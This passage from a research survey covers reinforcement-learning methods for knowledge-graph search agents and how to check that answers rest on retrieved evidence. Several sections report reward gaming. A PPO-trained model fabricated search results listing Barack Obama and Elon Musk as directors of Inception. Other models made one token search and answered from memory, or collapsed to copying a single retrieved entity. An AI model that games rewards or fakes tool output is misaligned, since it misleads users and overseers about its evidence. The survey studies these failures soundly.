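| A | Olympia | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | Washington | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | Seattle | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | Rosaceae | 0 | −0.58 |

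The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The software then makes everything the model wrote in attempt A more likely and everything it wrote in the other three less likely. If two attempts had been correct, the correct ones would have scored +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four had been correct or all four wrong, every score would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

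PPO, an older method, trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is going. GRPO uses the group's average instead. This saves memory, but it usually means generating many more attempts per question, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. GRPO also normally includes a KL penalty, which keeps the model from drifting too far from a fixed earlier copy of itself.

GRPO can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. In the DeepSeekMath experiments, reinforcement learning made the model's most common answer correct more often, but did not increase the share of problems the model could solve at least once in many tries. This is a good reason to start with imitation, which can teach the model enough about searching that some of its attempts succeed.

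### Search-on-Graph-R1: imitating a teacher that knows the way

Search-on-Graph-R1 (SoG-R1), from July 2026, combines the two methods. Every training question in its three benchmarks comes with a SPARQL query that gives the route to the answer. Sun and colleagues gave these queries and five worked examples to a large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, and asked it to turn each query into a series of searches.

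The teacher ran its searches on a live copy of Freebase, so the search results in its trajectories are real. The researchers kept a trajectory only if every search ran without an error and the final answer exactly matched the reference. They kept 99.6% of the trajectories for WebQSP, 96.0% for CWQ and 87.2% for GrailQA.

The student, Llama-3.1-8B, then learned to imitate these trajectories given only the question and the topic entities. Without the queries, it had to work out which links to follow. Since the teacher had the queries, its trajectories probably contain few mistakes for the student to learn from.

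Both models used the batched search tool, which makes it harder to skip unnamed records. Opening every record matters because the reward requires the complete set of answers. If an actor had 20 unnamed records and the model opened them one at a time, with a 98% chance of opening each, it would open all 20 on only about two questions in three. With the batched tool, the model copies the 20 identifiers into one request, and each row of the resulting table shows which record it came from. The model can still leave out an identifier, and none of the experiments compares the two tools directly.

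In the reinforcement learning stage, the student made eight attempts at each question. The reward for an attempt was a product:

reward = format × exact match × brevity

- Format is 1 if the model searched at least once and ended with a single, clean final answer. Otherwise it is 0.
- Exact match is 1 if the model's set of answers matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.
- Brevity starts at 1 and falls by 0.05 for each search beyond a threshold, but never below 0.3. The researchers set the threshold for each benchmark so that about three quarters of the teacher's trajectories fell within it.

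The software multiplies the three factors, so a wrong answer earns nothing, even if the model reaches it quickly. With a threshold of six searches, a correct answer after eight searches would earn 0.9.

Sun and colleagues describe brevity as a tie-breaker between correct attempts, but it can have a strong effect. If four attempts are all correct and earn 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, the standard GRPO formula gives the longest a relative score of −1.73. Training then pushes the model away from that correct attempt as hard as it pushed the model towards the only correct one in the table above. On questions that the model already answers reliably, training therefore mostly teaches it to produce shorter attempts.

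The format factor requires a search, but as with Search-R1, the answer does not have to come from the search results. A model could run one irrelevant search, answer "Olympia" from memory, and earn the full reward. Sun and colleagues state that they permit no fallback to memory, but the reward does not enforce this.

SoG-R1 scored 91.7% on WebQSP, 88.7% on CWQ and 90.0% on GrailQA, with a separate model trained for each benchmark. It beat prompted Search-on-Graph with GPT-4o by 13.6 points on CWQ, but by only 0.4 on WebQSP and 3.1 on GrailQA. Explore-on-Graph, which trains the same Llama model to reason over a static subgraph, did slightly better on WebQSP (92.8%) and GrailQA (92.1%) but worse on CWQ (82.6%).

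The next table shows what each training stage contributed. Sun and colleagues report two slightly different figures for several results, so the table gives both.

| Training | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% or 50.9% | 32.2% or 35.3% | 54.1% or 55.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 80.9% or 81.9% | 63.0% | 60.0% or 60.7% |
| Imitation only | 89.6% or 90.9% | 86.1% or 86.3% | 88.8% |
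| Both | 91.7% | 88.7% | 90.0% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the teacher. Reinforcement learning then added about 2.5 points on CWQ, 1.2 on GrailQA and either 0.8 or 2.1 on WebQSP. It helped more when the model had less to imitate, adding 7.8 points with 2,700 CWQ questions instead of 8,700.

The training also reduced the average number of searches, from 4.98 to 4.80 on CWQ questions that the model answered correctly and from 2.68 to 2.28 on WebQSP. The method does not seem to depend on Llama, since Qwen3-4B, a model half the size, scored 89.4% on CWQ after the same training.

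This method is hard to use elsewhere mainly because it needs a correct query for every training question, and few organisations will have these for their own graphs. GraphScout (Ying et al., March 2026) avoids this requirement by having a strong model start from a random node, explore the graph with up to ten tool calls, and write questions and answers. Smaller models such as Qwen3-4B then train on these questions and answers.

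### KG-R1: reinforcement learning without a teacher

KG-R1, which *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced, skips imitation altogether. Its main model, Qwen2.5-3B, learned to search through GRPO alone. It has four commands:

- list the relations that lead out of an entity
- list the relations that lead into it
- list the entities that a given relation leads to
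- list the entities that a given relation comes from

The replies mostly use readable names. When a search fails, the software returns the reason, for instance that the relation is not in the graph.

At each step, the model receives a reward for a well-formed response and for a valid search that returns results. At the end, it receives a reward for a correct answer and for having retrieved a correct answer at any point. Removing the per-step rewards reduced the CWQ score from 65.3% to 52.0%.

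With all its rewards, KG-R1 scored 82.8% Hits@1 on WebQSP and 65.3% on CWQ. Using Qwen2.5-7B instead made almost no difference (82.4% and 65.9%). The CWQ scores are close to the 63.0% that SoG-R1 reached with reinforcement learning alone, which suggests that KG-R1's lack of a teacher explains much of the gap between it and the full SoG-R1.

KG-R1 had an easier search in one respect. For each question, it built a small graph by going up to two hops out from the topic entities and from the correct answers. That method only works when the answer is already known.

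The results also show that the model relied partly on memory. On CWQ, it retrieved at least one correct answer for 52.1% of questions but answered 65.3% correctly, so for at least 13% of questions it gave a correct answer that appeared in none of its search results.

The design's four commands work on any knowledge graph. Without further training, the 3B model trained on WebQSP scored 83.4% on T-REx, a set of mostly simple questions about Wikidata, and 42.0% on the harder QALD-10.

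When the researchers replaced GRPO with PPO, the CWQ score fell to 35.7%. They conclude that GRPO is more stable, but the PPO run also lacked credit for individual steps. GRPO without that credit scored 52.0%, which is a fairer comparison and still 16 points higher.

The PPO run also produced an example of reward gaming, in which a model earns a reward without doing what the reward is meant to encourage. When asked who directed *Inception*, the model wrote fake search results that listed Christopher Nolan alongside Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others, then named all of them as directors. The answer matched those results, so someone comparing the two would not catch the error unless they knew which parts of the trajectory the model had written.

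### Giving credit to the right step

*OpCredit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses another weakness of GRPO, which gives every step in an attempt the same relative score, even though a successful attempt may include a useless search and a failed one may include several good ones. KG-R1's step rewards only partly solve this, because they check whether a search is valid, not whether it helps.

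OpCredit compares the choices that different attempts made at the same point. Suppose four attempts have all reached Washington by the same route:

| Next relation | Final answer | Reward | Plain GRPO score for this step | OpCredit score for this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | Olympia | 1 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| capital | Washington | 0 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| largest city | Seattle | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
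| largest city | Seattle | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The second attempt followed the right link but then misread the result. Plain GRPO makes that step less likely. Attempts that followed "capital" earned 0.5 on average, above the overall average of 0.25, so OpCredit makes the step more likely in both attempts. It also gives separate credit for any step that brings the search closer to a correct answer, whatever happens afterwards. Calculating this credit requires the correct answer, but only during training.

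Li and colleagues tested the method on WebQSP, CWQ and GrailQA with three models, and it improved on supervised fine-tuning in all nine combinations of dataset and model. With Qwen2.5-7B, each of the two kinds of credit beat plain GRPO. Credit for getting closer to the answer helped more than credit from comparing choices, and using both worked best.

### Seven reward designs and four failures

Any reward for intermediate steps lets the model increase its total reward by means other than answering correctly. *KG-Hopper* (2026) describes a system that gives a reward of 0.5 for one search and 0.8 for two or more, even if they return nothing useful, so two pointless searches would receive the full 0.8. The method in *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) limits this kind of gaming by rewarding reasoning that mentions entities on the correct path only if the final answer is also correct.

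The most detailed study of how such rewards go wrong is *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (Sun and Kazakov, May 2026). Sun and Kazakov trained Qwen2.5-7B on CWQ with the same four commands as KG-R1, but made the interface as bare as possible. They report that every entity appears as an opaque identifier such as m.0d3k14, and that a failed search returns an empty list with no explanation. The model can search up to five times.

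They began with supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 trajectories, which a program had assembled from the known paths and a few fixed templates. They then tried seven reward designs. In some runs they also changed the starting model or the KL penalty, so the reward wasn't always the only difference. In the table, "via search" is the share of all questions for which the model gave a correct answer containing an entity it had retrieved.

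| What earned the reward | Exact match | Via search | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 0% | – | Never used the right format |
| Correct answer only, with Search-R1's settings | 0% | 0% | Never used the right format |
| Correct answer, valid searches, a relation on the known path, and reasoning that fits the searches | 32.5% | 0.03% | Made one token search, then answered from memory |
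| Correct answer, using different commands, and non-empty results | 32.2% at step 100 | 3.0% | Format fell apart by step 250 |
| The same, with a KL penalty five times as strong | 38.4% | 3.8% | Stable for at least 400 steps |
| Correct answer, using different commands, and answers that contain a retrieved entity | 39.5% at step 250 | 9.6% | Collapsed to 0% by step 300 |
| Same reward as the fourth design, after imitating its own successes | 40.0% | 5.8% | Stable |

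The first failure follows partly from how GRPO works. After fine-tuning, the model got only one or two questions in every 1,000 exactly right. If all eight attempts at a question fail, they get the same exact-match reward, so GRPO has no difference to learn from. The 0% also understates how often the model produced the correct answer. With Search-R1's settings, its output contained the correct answer 36% of the time, but never in the required format.

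In the second failure, the model made exactly one search per question. It always requested the relations leading out of an entity, the only command that never returned an empty result. The model received credit for a valid search but did not use what it found. Only one of 3,531 answers was both correct and based on something the model had retrieved. When Sun and Kazakov gave the model 16 tries at each of 500 questions, the search tool made no measurable difference. With the next two designs, the tool raised the share of questions solved at least once by 14 and 11 percentage points.

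In the third failure, training began well, but the reward did not preserve the format. By step 150 the model was writing its search requests inside its private reasoning, and by step 200 the software could no longer read them. The stronger KL penalty, which kept the model closer to its fine-tuned starting point, prevented this for at least 400 steps.

### The collapse

The fourth failure was the most dramatic because the training had seemed to work. Sun and Kazakov started from the stable model and added a reward for each search that returned an entity appearing in the model's final answer, which the software could check without knowing the correct answer.

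Over 250 training steps, the share of questions the model answered correctly with a retrieved entity rose from 3.8% to 9.6%. The number of searches stayed at about three per question, so the searches were improving. Within the next 50 steps, that share fell to zero, exact match fell from 39.5% to zero, and the average number of searches fell from three to one. The model never recovered. The same thing happened in all four runs, which used different random seeds, although the researchers had changed no settings.

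Even at its peak, the model answered mostly from memory. Only 338 of its 1,392 correct answers contained an entity it had retrieved.

Sun and Kazakov attribute this to the model learning to run one search, copy any entity from the result and stop. On the apple-tree question, it could look up the tree's botanical family and answer "Rosaceae". The retrieval credit was the fraction of searches that returned something used in the answer, so a model that searched once and copied the result would earn full retrieval credit, while one that searched three times and used one result would earn a third.

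They present this as a hypothesis, but there is good evidence for it. The total reward peaked at step 300, after exact match had already reached zero, and the model's search requests became more uniform while the rest of its text hardly changed. However, half of the reward was for using a variety of commands, and it is puzzling that this half also peaked at step 300, since a single search should have reduced it.

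Two small experiments with 200 questions tested possible remedies. In the first, the software replaced empty results with messages explaining whether the entity or the relation was the problem. The model still collapsed in both runs, this time by step 150. In the second, the model could earn the retrieval credit only after two different searches had returned something. None of the three runs collapsed before they ended at steps 300, 350 and 400, and the model kept making three searches per question.

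This is strong evidence that the immediate cause was a loophole in the reward, not the lack of error messages. But the fix may not be permanent, because a model could still learn to make two easy searches and copy an entity from one of them. The experiments may have been too short to show this.

Search can also disappear without reward gaming. Sun and Kazakov gave Llama-3.1-8B-Base the same training as their best Qwen model, and it stopped searching altogether within 50 steps. Its exact match rose from 28.4% to 32.7% in that time, so anyone watching only that score would have thought the training was going well.

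### Is the interface to blame?

Models of this size have learned to use Python and web search with similar training. Sun and Kazakov suggest four reasons why a bare graph interface is harder. They also used a fixed set of rules to assign each of their best model's 2,119 errors to one of the four:

| Proposed cause | Explanation | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failure | An empty list doesn't show whether the entity, the relation or both were wrong. A Python error names the line that failed. | 55.2% |
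| Unfamiliar symbols | Identifiers and relation names such as people.person.place_of_birth look little like ordinary language. | 23.6% |
| Exact copying between searches | The model has to carry meaningless identifiers from one search to the next without changing a character. | 7.8% |
| Lack of practice | The model has probably seen much less Freebase navigation than Python or web search in the text it learned from. | 13.4% |

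The percentages describe the errors but don't establish what caused them. Sun and Kazakov themselves call the four causes a way of organising the failures.

GPT-4o, a larger model, also struggled with the interface. With the same commands and no training, its output contained the correct answer to only 6.2% of 500 questions. In a subset of 200 questions, it reported that it could not retrieve what it needed for about 78%. GPT-4o can answer about half of CWQ from memory, so the instructions or the tool seem to have discouraged it from answering that way.

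The graph contained an answer within two hops for 99.5% of CWQ questions, so missing facts were not the main problem. Errors in choosing relations looked like a more promising explanation. In 818 of the best model's failures, the searches found nothing relevant. In 70% of those, the relation in the first search differed from a correct one by at most one character.

To test this, the researchers replaced only the relation in every search with the correct one. Exact match rose by just 0.20 points, or about seven questions. When they instead replaced only the entities, it rose by 0.42 points, or about 15 questions. Both changes are well within the margin of error.

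A search needs both the right relation and the right entity, so the two tests do not show that either is unimportant. Asking for the capital of Apple Tree returns nothing, and so does asking for the botanical family of Washington. Correcting both at once might have helped much more, but Sun and Kazakov did not test this.

They also traced the causes of 1,958 errors that depended on retrieval, leaving out 165 trajectories with malformed searches. In 95.4% of these errors, the model failed to put together a series of searches that led to the answer. In the other 4.6%, it retrieved what it needed but failed to extract the answer. More careful reading of the results would therefore have prevented very few of these errors.

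It is also unclear how opaque the interface was. The reference answers are names, and an answer counted as "via search" only if it was correct and contained an entity exactly as the tool had returned it. At least some of the tool's replies must therefore have contained readable names.

### Why 40% and 88.7% are hard to compare

Sun and Kazakov's best model got 40.0% on CWQ, and SoG-R1 got 88.7%. It is tempting to attribute the difference to SoG-R1's friendlier tool, which returns tables with readable names. But the two systems differ in many other ways, as does KG-R1:

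| | Sun and Kazakov's best model | KG-R1 | SoG-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ score | 40.0% | 65.9% | 88.7% |
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Trajectories imitated | 5,000 from templates, then 14,082 of its own | None | 8,700 from a 235B teacher |
| Graph | 8.3 million triples from Freebase | A small graph for each question, built partly from the answers | Full Freebase |
| Limit | 5 searches | 5 turns | 15 turns |
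| Measure | Strict exact match | Hits@1 | Exact match, treated as equal to Hits@1 |

Much of the gap existed before either team used any rewards. After imitation alone, SoG-R1 scored about 86%, while Sun and Kazakov's model scored close to zero. The latter averaged 4.96 searches per question with a limit of five, so it probably ran out of searches before it could answer. The examples each model imitated are therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the gap as the interface.

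Sun and Kazakov improved their results by training the model on its own successful trajectories. They ran the stable model on 27,639 training examples and kept the trajectories in which it answered correctly with a retrieved entity. About 51% of the trajectories qualified, although the same model had done this on only 3.8% of test questions. They don't explain the difference. The model may have memorised many of the training questions, in which case the trajectories would teach it less about searching than their number suggests.

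A more lenient measure could also have raised the best model's score by up to about 10 points, because its output contained the correct answer 49.5% of the time.

KG-R1 is the closest comparison, since it used the same base model and the same four commands with readable names and error messages. It scored 26 points higher, but it also had different rewards, more lenient scoring and graphs built around the answers. In Sun and Kazakov's test, adding error messages to the fourth reward design raised its peak score from 34.0% to about 37% on 200 questions, a gain of five or six questions.

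Sun and Kazakov cite another system, GraphWalker, that reached 79.6% exact match on CWQ with Qwen2.5-7B, so the base model is clearly not what limits performance. GraphWalker also used about 21,000 example trajectories and additional software to rank results. To measure the effect of the interface, researchers would need to keep the model, examples, rewards, graph and scoring the same, and change only the names and error messages.

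## Checking that retrieved facts support the answer

A model can score well on a benchmark, and receive its full reward in training, without finding the evidence for its answers. To detect this, researchers have to compare the triples its searches returned with those the answer needs. In October 2026, Sun and colleagues published exact definitions for this comparison and presented FoG, a method that trains small models to collect the evidence.

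### Correct, reached and supported

The definitions separate three things that a single score mixes together:

- An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer.
- It is reached if the reference answer appears anywhere in the search results.
- It is supported if the question's formal query, run on the retrieved triples alone, returns the reference answer.

The query for the apple-tree question needs three triples. They link Apple Tree to the export record, the record to Washington, and Washington to Olympia. Here are four possible attempts:

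| What the model does | Answer | Correct | Reached | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the record and Washington, then recalls the capital | Olympia | Yes | No | No |
| Recalls that the state is Washington, then looks up its capital | Olympia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finds all three triples | Olympia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finds all three triples, then misreads them | Seattle | No | Yes | Yes |

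The last row looks odd because "reached" and "supported" describe the evidence for the reference answer, regardless of what the model answers. A supported attempt can therefore end in a false answer, so a check for trustworthy answers must require attempts to be both correct and supported.

The case in the second row is easy to mistake for good searching. *A²TGPO* (2026), a paper on training models to search text, includes a real example. Asked for the capital of the state where the Space Needle is, the model recalls that the tower is in Seattle, Washington, and searches only for the capital of Washington. The results confirm that the capital is Olympia, but the model never looked up the tower's location.

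A search can also find the right name without retrieving enough evidence to support it. Sun and colleagues examined one such path for the question of who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1999. It links politicians to the office of prime minister but gives no dates. The politicians it retrieves include the right person, but none of the retrieved facts show who held the office that year.

### Measuring how much evidence a model found

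Evidence coverage gives partial credit. If *T* is the set of triples a model retrieved and *S* is the set the answer needs, then

coverage = |*T* ∩ *S*| / |*S*|

where |*S*| is the number of triples in *S*. On the apple-tree question, a model that recalls only the capital has a coverage of 2/3. A model that looks up only the capital has a coverage of 1/3, although its search did reach the answer.

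In practice too, a system can reach the correct answer without covering all the evidence. Sun and colleagues compared three systems on a question that asks for an airline that has Embraer 195 aircraft and whose home airport is named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. The evidence consists of four triples, which identify her father, the airport, the airline with a hub there and the aircraft it operates. All three systems correctly answered "Kenya Airways".

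FoG made nine searches and found all four triples. Plan-on-Graph found only one, linking the Embraer 195 to Kenya Airways, and then stopped. Its answer still named the right airport, which it had not looked up. Think-on-Graph also found only one triple, identifying the father as Jomo Kenyatta, after four rounds of searching. Its other paths led to places such as Mount Kenya and São Paulo, none included the airline, and it did not reach the answer.

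Coverage, the share of the evidence that a system retrieves, doesn't fall when the system also retrieves irrelevant facts. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) reports that SubgraphRAG, set to fetch 200 triples per question, covered 79% of the evidence, but only 1.3% of what it fetched was evidence. A person checking an answer would therefore have to pick out two or three useful triples from 200.

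### How often agents answer without evidence

Sun and colleagues measured coverage on two benchmarks based on Wikidata. GTSQA, which Cattaneo and colleagues created, lists the triples needed to answer each question. WikiWebQuestions, which adapts real users' questions to Wikidata, has no such lists, so a language model judged which paths supported each answer. Human annotators agreed with the model on 93% of 200 paths.

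| System and model | WikiWebQuestions: correct | Reached | Coverage | GTSQA: correct | Reached | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 71.89% | 75.66% | 69.85% | 39.33% | 35.70% | 25.38% |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 72.75% | 73.53% | 68.79% | 42.36% | 50.99% | 37.34% |
| KG-R1, Qwen3-4B | 73.01% | 82.28% | 74.50% | 47.73% | 61.41% | 54.05% |
| FoG, Qwen3-4B | 76.93% | 86.35% | 78.34% | 50.52% | 65.34% | 58.64% |

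On GTSQA, the share of questions Plan-on-Graph answered correctly was 3.63 points higher than the share for which its search found the answer. At least 9.2% of its correct answers (3.63 out of 39.33) therefore never appeared in a search result. The true share is probably higher, because the model must also have got some questions wrong after finding the answer.

The coverage column gives a tighter limit. The share of questions with full coverage can't exceed the average coverage, which was 25.38% for Plan-on-Graph. Plan-on-Graph answered 39.33% of questions correctly, so at least 13.95 points, more than a third of its correct answers, came from questions where it lacked some of the listed evidence. The same calculation gives at least 12% for Think-on-Graph.

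KG-R1 failed to retrieve 45.95% of the necessary triples on GTSQA, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that rewarding correct answers doesn't train a model to collect evidence. This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because the average includes the 52% of questions that KG-R1 got wrong, where poor coverage is expected. The overall figure would be the same if all its correct answers had full coverage and its wrong ones averaged 12%. That is unlikely, but ruling it out requires the share of correct answers with full coverage, which Sun and colleagues don't report for any system.

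Cattaneo and colleagues had already tested Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph on GTSQA with two models. The last column shows the same subtraction for their results.

| System and model | Correct | Reached | Correct answers not reached, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 32.9% | 31.8% | 3% |
| Plan-on-Graph, GPT-5-mini | 41.7% | 35.8% | 14% |
| Think-on-Graph, GPT-4o-mini | 45.7% | 41.6% | 9% |
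| Think-on-Graph, GPT-5-mini | 53.0% | 36.1% | 32% |

With GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-4o-mini, Think-on-Graph answered more questions correctly, but its search reached fewer of the answers. Without a graph, GPT-5-mini answered 31.4% of the questions from what it learned in training, compared with 20.9% for GPT-4o-mini. A higher score after a change of model is therefore poor evidence that the search improved.

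The 32% is probably somewhat too high. When Think-on-Graph runs out of steps and answers from memory, Cattaneo and colleagues count it as having retrieved nothing, even if it retrieved useful triples earlier. This may also be why Sun and colleagues, who count every triple returned, report a higher reached rate for Think-on-Graph with GPT-4o-mini (51.0% against 41.6%).

Plan-on-Graph has a different weakness in that it often stops too early. One GTSQA question asks who wrote the lyrics of the national anthem of the country that is home to the Nauru reed warbler. Plan-on-Graph retrieved the triple linking the bird to Nauru, treated that as enough evidence, and answered wrongly. GPT-5-mini on its own correctly named the country and the anthem but credited the lyrics to a former president, Hammer DeRoburt. Think-on-Graph followed all three links and found the actual lyricist, Margaret Hendrie.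 Answering from memory produced "Kenya Airways", but it can just as easily produce a hallucination.

### Making it harder to answer from memory

One precaution is to use a model that can answer fewer of the questions from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models on 3,869 benchmark questions without search. DeepSeek got 36.7% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.6%, so the paper used Qwen3-32B to write the answers in its text-search experiments. This reduces the problem, but nearly one answer in five could still come from memory.

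Another precaution is to reject last-minute guesses. Many systems ask the model for a final guess when it runs out of searches, and count the guess if it is right. *Graph Explorer* (Chen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) instead counts an answer only if the model has made at least one search and formally finishes within its limit. The table shows how this rule affected Qwen3-8B's results on 1,000 questions from CWQ.

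| System | Guesses allowed | Guesses banned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 39.2% | 14.4% |
| Plan-on-Graph | 56.8% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by Chen and colleagues | 78.4% | 74.0% |

Most of the untrained model's correct answers were final guesses. But the rule, like the search requirement in SoG-R1's reward, doesn't check that the answer came from the results.

### FoG: writing questions from the answer backwards

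A reward for evidence requires a list of the necessary triples for every training question. Working these out for existing questions means tracing and checking many possible paths. FoG avoids this by writing new questions around triples it has already chosen. Applied to the apple-tree question, the method would work like this:

1. Software picks an entity from Wikidata to be the answer, such as Olympia, and collects some of the triples around it.
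2. A large teacher model, Kimi-K2, writes a one-hop question with that answer: "Which city is the capital of Washington?" It also supplies a formal query and the triple behind the question.
3. The teacher replaces a named entity with a description that identifies it. "Washington" becomes "the state where the major export is apple trees", and the triples behind that description join the list.
4. The software checks that the query still returns Olympia and doesn't return too many other answers.
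5. It discards the question if some of the named entities are unnecessary. If a question named both an airport and an aircraft, for example, and the airport alone identified the airline, a model could ignore the aircraft.

FoG lengthens questions by repeating the third step up to twice, so they have one to three hops. From 20,000 starting entities, Sun and colleagues got 6,588 usable questions, using about 17.5 calls to the teacher for each. In an audit of 200 candidates, the last check missed an unnecessary entity in 1.5% of cases.

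The student models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B, first imitated search trajectories from the teacher and then trained with GRPO. The reward for each attempt has four parts:

- up to 0.7 for the overlap between the answer and the reference
- 0.3 for reaching the reference answer
- up to 0.5 for well-formed steps that run without errors
- up to 1.0 for evidence coverage

Leaving aside the reward for well-formed steps, a model that guessed "Washington" and looked up only its capital would get 1.0 without the coverage reward, the same as one that found all three triples. With coverage added, the shortcut gets 1.33 and the full search gets 2.0. KG-R1's retrieval reward in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* has the same gap as the version without coverage, since it requires only that a correct answer appear somewhere in the results.

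With these weights, an attempt that finds all three triples but wrongly answers "Seattle" earns 1.3, almost as much as the shortcut that ends in the right answer. *CoEvoKG* (2026) avoids this by counting support from the graph only when the answer is also correct. But under this rule, when every attempt at a hard question fails, even the attempts that came closest get no credit. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026), which trains small models to search text, uses coverage in such cases. When no attempt in a group earns the full reward, the software resumes the most promising one from partway through.

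### Paying once for each triple

FoG credits each search for the necessary triples it is the first to find. If three triples are necessary, each is worth a third of a point.

If every find earned credit, a model could retrieve the same triple six times and collect two points, twice as much as for finding all three once. Sun and colleagues tested this version with Qwen3-4B on GTSQA, along with one that gave all the credit for coverage to the last step:

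| When evidence earns credit | Correct | Coverage | Searches that repeat a find |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first time only | 50.5% | 58.6% | 8.6% |
| Every time | 47.0% | 52.2% | 29.4% |
| At the last step | 46.7% | 54.3% | 11.8% |

Rewarding the model every time it found evidence more than tripled the rate of repeated searches. Neither alternative was more accurate than training with no reward for evidence, which scored 47.0%, so the timing of the reward mattered as much as whether evidence was rewarded.

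### What the evidence reward added

The cleanest test of the idea changes only the reward and keeps the model, starting point and training questions the same. All figures are averages over three training runs of Qwen3-4B.

| Training | WikiWebQuestions: correct | Coverage | GTSQA: correct | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 70.1% | 70.6% | 46.2% | 49.9% |
| Rewards, but none for evidence | 74.4% | 72.9% | 47.0% | 51.4% |
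| Rewards, with a model judging the reasoning | 75.4% | 74.1% | 48.3% | 53.4% |
| All rewards except the one for valid steps | 76.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% | 57.2% |
| Full FoG | 76.9% | 78.3% | 50.5% | 58.6% |

Ordinary rewards raised coverage by only about 2 points on each benchmark. The evidence reward then raised coverage by another 5.4 and 7.2 points, and accuracy by 2.6 and 3.6 points. These gains are well above the variation between training runs, which was about half a point.

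In the third row, the software used a language model's score of the reasoning in place of coverage. This change raised coverage by less than 2 points. Sun and colleagues conclude that judging how plausible the reasoning sounds is a weaker signal than checking which triples were retrieved. Their comparison on coverage slightly favours FoG, which trains directly on coverage, while the judge doesn't. On accuracy, which favours neither, FoG's lead over the judge was smaller, at 1.5 and 2.3 points.

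Results from Cattaneo and colleagues may help explain why collecting more evidence makes answers more accurate. When they grouped GTSQA questions by the shape of the evidence, accuracy closely tracked coverage (a correlation of 0.97 using GPT-5-mini). It was much less closely tied to whether the search had reached the answer. For example, a list of cities that includes Olympia is of little use to a model without the facts that identify which state the question means. FoG's results mostly fit this explanation. Its lead over KG-R1 grew from 1.4 points on one-hop questions to 5.0 on three-hop questions, but shrank to 2.0 on four-hop questions, which were longer than any it had trained on.

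On GTSQA, FoG still answered only 50.52% of questions correctly, although its search found the right answer for 65.34%. So on at least one question in seven, the model gave a different answer even though the right one was in the search results.

The benefit partly carried over to another graph. Without any training on Freebase, FoG scored 77.2% on WebQSP, compared with 71.6% after imitation alone. Sun and colleagues suggest it had learned a general habit of looking for evidence. But they didn't report coverage for that test, and models can answer many WebQSP questions from memory.

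### Whether the model used what it found

Coverage measures whether the model retrieved the facts from the graph, but not whether it used them. A model could retrieve all three triples, ignore them and write "Olympia" from memory, and its trajectory would look the same as if it had relied on them. A user could still check the answer, which is useful, but couldn't assume that the model would follow the evidence when it conflicted with the model's memory.

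Chen and colleagues tested whether their trained Qwen3-8B relied on retrieved evidence by withholding it. For each question, they removed the relations on the reference path from the lists given to the model, but left the graph unchanged. Accuracy fell from 73.7% to 6.0%, even though the model could still have entered a hidden relation, found another route or answered from memory.

Hiding a relation from the model gives much better evidence that it relies on the graph than a coverage score does. But the model had been trained to use only names it could see, so hiding a relation may have left it stuck, and because guesses were banned, a stuck model scored zero. The test shows that the model needed the search in order to succeed, but not that it used each triple. Sun and colleagues ran no comparable test on FoG.

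### Other valid paths, and graphs that are wrong

A coverage score can also be too low for a well-supported answer. One GTSQA question asks which country contains the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge, a Dutch village. The listed evidence links the village to the municipality of Emmen, and Emmen to the Netherlands. Wikidata also links the village directly to the Netherlands. A model that used only the direct link would get a coverage score of zero, even though its answer would be well supported.

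Accepting any path that ends at the right answer would be too lenient. For example, one question asks for the canonization status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The answer is "saint", and the correct path runs through his child and grandchild. But Gregory was also a saint, so a single link from him leads to the same answer without providing any evidence about the grandchild.

Running the formal query on the retrieved triples solves only part of this problem. If Freebase had two export records linking apple trees to Washington, the query would accept either, whereas a fixed list might include only one. But the query specifies which relations to follow, so it would reject the direct link from Nieuw-Weerdinge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a question may have other sets of supporting triples. Their reward therefore discourages some valid shortcuts, and their coverage figures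 probably understate how often the systems had enough evidence.

None of these measures can detect a false triple. GTSQA's reference answers come from Wikidata, so if Wikidata has a fact wrong, an answer that repeats the error can count as correct, reached and supported, while the true answer counts as wrong.

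## When the graph lacks the answer or holds a false one

Using a coverage score means assuming that the graph contains the evidence. When it doesn't, a model can infer the missing fact from other triples, look it up in another source, or abstain. Researchers have built tests of how models handle missing facts by deleting facts from the graph.

### Two ways to make a graph incomplete

The standard benchmarks exclude questions that the graph couldn't answer, so researchers have to create the gaps afterwards. Many follow the method of *Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024), which deletes a random share, often 40%, of the triples on the path from the topic entity to the answer. It also deletes every other link between the two entities in each deleted triple. Questions with more hops are more likely to lose part of their path. If each triple had an independent 40% chance of deletion,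 a one-hop question would keep its path 60% of the time, but the three-hop apple-tree question would keep its whole path only 22% of the time (0.6³).

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues object in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?* (2025) that randomly deleting parts of the graph can remove every path to the answer. A lower score may then mean either that the model reasons badly or that the graph no longer contains the information it needs.

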